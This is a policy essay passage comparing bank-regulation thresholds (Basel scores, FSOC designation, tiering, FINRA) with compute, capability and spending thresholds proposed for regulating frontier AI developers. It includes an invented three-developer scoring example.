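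The main objection to adding a second measure to the threshold with an "or" is that the best candidates are available late and are easy to manipulate. Nobody knows how many users a model will have until it is released, or exactly what it can do until its training ends. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer could deliberately make a model do badly on the chosen tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under regulation.

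In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes defining frontier models by benchmark results and expects companies to want the prestige of qualifying. That incentive could work for general ability, which companies already advertise, but few customers will choose a model because it can help make a pathogen. It seems safer to keep a compute threshold as the automatic trigger and use test results only to add models that fall below it.

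### An invented score for three developers

Regulators could go further and copy the Basel method, scoring AI developers on several measures at once. The following example is invented. Three imaginary developers make up the whole industry, and a regulator calculates each one's share of four totals:

| Measure | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Users | 25% | 70% | 5% |
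| Dangerous-capability tests passed | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Research spending | 45% | 30% | 25% |

As in the Basel method, a developer's score is the weighted average of its shares, in basis points:

| Weights | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 25% each | 4,000 | 3,750 | 2,250 |
| Users 70%, the others 10% each | 3,100 | 5,700 | 1,200 |
| Capability 70%, the others 10% each | 3,400 | 2,700 | 3,900 |

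Each developer can rank first under some choice of weights. Raising the weight on users from 25 to 30 percent is enough to put Birch ahead of Alder if the other three weights stay equal to one another. Cedar ranks first only when the weight on capability is more than 60 percent.

The Basel indicators are all meant to reflect the same thing, the damage a bank's failure would do. For AI, the number of users reflects how many people depend on a developer, while the capability tests reflect what a criminal could do with its models. Averaging the two lets a low figure on one offset a high figure on the other. With equal weights, Cedar comes last even though its models are the most useful to an attacker. The Fed rejected a weighted average for a similar reason when it designed its tailoring categories, and separate thresholds would suit AI better too.

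Shares also fail to show a danger that grows at every developer at once. Suppose Cedar's models pass 10 of 100 tests this year, Alder's pass 6 and Birch's pass 4, and next year the figures are 50, 30 and 20. Each developer's share and score stay the same, even though Birch's models, still the weakest, pass twice as many tests next year as Cedar's do this year. A rule covering any developer whose models pass at least 10 tests would cover only Cedar this year but all three developers next year.

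A newcomer can also distort the shares. If a fourth developer had entered in the first year and also passed 10 tests, Cedar's share would have fallen from 50 to 33 percent even if Cedar's models had stayed the same.

### The burden of proof in the middle

The 2018 law made the Fed justify any stricter standards for most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's AI Act instead puts the burden on the provider, which has to show that its model poses no systemic risk. A similar middle band for AI would naturally lie between that threshold and the American one at 10²⁶.

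One argument for putting the burden on the Fed was that it had data on every bank, while each bank mainly knew its own books. In AI, the developer has most of the evidence. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) says that outside evaluators get access to models one release at a time, at the company's discretion and under nondisclosure agreements. A regulator with such limited access would struggle to prove that a model was dangerous. FSOC took 17 months to designate MetLife, and an AI model could be out of date by then.

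However, a developer may find it just as hard to prove that a model is safe. Heim and Koessler note that testers can easily miss a model's abilities, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the model lacks it. If the regulator demanded certainty, no developer could rebut the presumption, and the middle band would become an ordinary fixed threshold. Regulators could avoid this by publishing in advance which test results would exempt a model from the stricter duties, much as Kathryn Judge's plan for banks relied on agreed indicators. The exemption would have to be provisional, since Nguyen and colleagues point out that models change between tests and that the science of measuring them is not settled. Under those conditions, the case for putting the burden of proof on the company is stronger for AI than it was for banks.

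### Updating the number

Congress left the $50 billion line unchanged for eight years, and the Fed could not change it for the most important standards. A compute threshold can go out of date much faster. Heim and Koessler want officials to check the threshold at least every couple of months. In a policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes a review at least once a year.

Lawmakers have to decide who may change the threshold. Bullock and colleagues explain that an agency can act faster than a legislature and usually knows the subject better, but that companies have more grounds for challenging a regulation in court than for challenging a statute. A legislature can combine the two approaches by writing a broad definition into law and letting an agency set the details. But an agency can also weaken a threshold, and FSOC's repeated changes to its guidance show how closely such decisions can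 follow elections. Requiring the agency to publish its evidence and reasons would reduce this risk but not remove it.

The bank precedent could mislead legislators about which way to adjust a compute threshold. Indexing raises an asset threshold as the economy grows, but a compute threshold may need to fall as training methods improve. Suppose a legislature indexed the 10²⁶ threshold to the compute used in the largest training runs, which was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. After two years the threshold would be 1.6 × 10²⁷. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a new model as capable as the original 10²⁶ one would by then need only about 2.8 × 10²⁴. The indexed threshold would be almost 600 times too high to cover that model, and an unchanged threshold would be 36 times too high.

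An automatic reduction could also lower the threshold too quickly. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains only set an upper limit on how quickly the threshold may need to fall. If AI helps defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers can use them, a given hacking ability becomes less dangerous, and the threshold could fall more slowly or even rise. It could also rise if officials learned that the models just above it were harmless.

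Dollar amounts in AI law need the usual indexing for inflation. Anthropic's framework adjusts its revenue threshold for inflation but leaves its compute threshold to an annual review. It also suggests adding a capability threshold later, because dangerous models may eventually need less compute.

### Several tiers

Banks seem to cluster less just below a threshold when requirements rise in smaller steps, so a compute law could spread its duties over several tiers. For example, developers might have to notify the regulator at 10²⁵ FLOP, publish a safety framework at 10²⁶ FLOP, and pay for an outside evaluation only if a model did well on tests of dangerous abilities.

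Too many compute tiers would give a false impression of precision. One company's models have differed about 40-fold in the compute they needed to reach the same test score, so a boundary between 3 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ would mean very little. A few tiers at least a factor of ten apart make more sense, and test results should determine the heaviest duties.

It is also unclear how much avoidance the tiers would prevent. Training with less compute usually produces a weaker model, which already discourages avoidance, but a developer with better methods can stay below a threshold and lose little capability. Economists can't measure bunching just below thresholds among AI models as they have among banks, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use in training.

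### Where the comparison breaks down

Banks report their assets every quarter under established accounting rules, and auditors and examiners can check the figures. Training compute is largely self-reported. Cloud companies could check their customers' figures, but if a developer owns its data centers, no outside supplier has the records.

Lawmakers also have to decide what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a compute rule must answer:

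- Does the compute from a failed training run count?
- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training?
- If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, does the law cover a small model built with that design?

Each question has several reasonable answers. If states choose different ones, a model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

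Bank scores estimate the damage if a bank stops working, whereas AI laws mostly address harm from a model that works. Extra capital can absorb a bank's losses, but it can't stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen. The two fields overlap when many people depend on the same system. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine an AI system with hundreds of millions of users, including businesses and government agencies, in which a single attack causes failures across the economy. This could happen even if the model weren't capable of catastrophe, so the number of users would be a better measure of that danger than training compute.

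A bank can also become less dangerous after it crosses a threshold. GE Capital sold most of its business and left FSOC's list. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, and *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how the US government forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for a time. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters that let anyone run it, nobody can recall every copy. Thomas would allow American companies to offer such models only if a supervisor had tested and registered them. This rule could limit commercial use but wouldn't stop a criminal with a private copy.

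AI rules have to take effect sooner than bank rules, because a developer could release several generations of models in the time banks are given to comply. A bank whose G-SIB surcharge rises has more than a year to meet it, and SVB's group spent over two years above $100 billion without a Fed stress test.

### Covering developers instead of models

The broader lesson Ball and Ramakrishnan draw from finance is that the law should regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI systems instead of particular models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one.

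They compare banks with drug manufacturers. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators have to watch the company. They think AI is more like banking, because a developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Rules applied to one model at a time could miss all of these risks.

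A rule for developers also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A company could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found, whether they came from a new training run, an upgrade or a new tool. The spending threshold would probably need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models.

A company could divide its research among subsidiaries to keep each one's spending below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators already deal with this by asking who controls each firm, and that so few companies are at the frontier that any such scheme would be obvious. They give more weight to the objection that a spending threshold would miss dangerous models from smaller developers. They concede that if many companies behind the frontier could build a model that helps make biological weapons,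 rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough.

Research spending is itself a size proxy, so a threshold based on it could cover a company that spent heavily on mediocre models and miss an efficient competitor. But spending is easier to verify than compute because auditors already check companies' accounts, although officials would still have to decide which research counted. The rule would also almost certainly have covered Anthropic in 2026, whether or not any single model passed 10²⁶.

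Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a compromise in which training one model above a compute threshold brings the whole company under the rules. California's law already does much of this for large developers. Anthropic has also moved toward a test that combines compute with revenue or spending. In July 2025 it suggested covering companies with $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Its 2026 framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

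### A FINRA for AI

Other proposals borrow an institution from finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers and dealers. The securities industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a similar body for AI. Demis Hassabis had just proposed one and hoped it would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before its developer could offer it in the United States.

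FINRA's example doesn't show which developers should have to join a similar body for AI, because most brokers and dealers must belong to FINRA whatever their size. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes starting with developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but acknowledges that this standard is both too broad and too narrow. Thomas would start with the same threshold and add case-by-case designation for newcomers that had clearly organized themselves to evade the rules.

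| Proposal | Who or what it covers | Who updates the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Developers spending over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research | Policymakers |
| Anthropic | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP that also pass a revenue or spending test | A government agency |
| Google | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, until a capability standard replaces it | A federal standards institute or the new body |
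| Hassabis | Models that reach set levels on benchmarks | The new body |
| Thomas | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus designated ones | The federal supervisor |

Thomas keeps control of the threshold away from the industry body because its members would gain from setting it in their own favor. The 2026 dispute over the G-SIB surcharge suggests this concern is realistic, since the largest American banks disagreed about a formula that affected them differently. Designation under Thomas's plan would be narrower than FSOC's power because it targets evasion. That might make it easier to defend in court, but a developer that built a dangerous model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wasn't trying to evade the threshold would escape both the threshold and designation.

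An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that self-regulation may not stay private. When Congress set up securities self-regulation in the 1930s, it meant the SEC to have a limited role. Congress expanded the agency's powers in 1975, after the industry's own bodies left gaps, and federal officials gradually took more control. The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private body. A federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could block a model's release would face the same problem, and closer government supervision would make it slower.

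The Cato essay proposes several smaller bodies instead, each specializing in one danger and supervised by a federal agency that knows the subject. The agency would make or promptly review any decision to keep a developer out of the market. But a single public office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would define the capability levels at which the rules start to apply. Thomas's plan is close to Cato's on this point, while Google and Hassabis would let the industry-funded body help decide whom it regulates. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes the related complaint that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

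Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated. They propose using only money from outside the industry to write the safety standards, but letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. The same worry about who pays applies to the outside auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the White House accord of September 2026.

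Some people want a stronger public authority. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a self-regulatory body as one part of the system but not as a substitute for the rest. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from its first day. Even an agency with that power would need a rule for deciding which models to examine. If the rule were a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the agency might never see a more efficient model that fell below the threshold but was just as dangerous.
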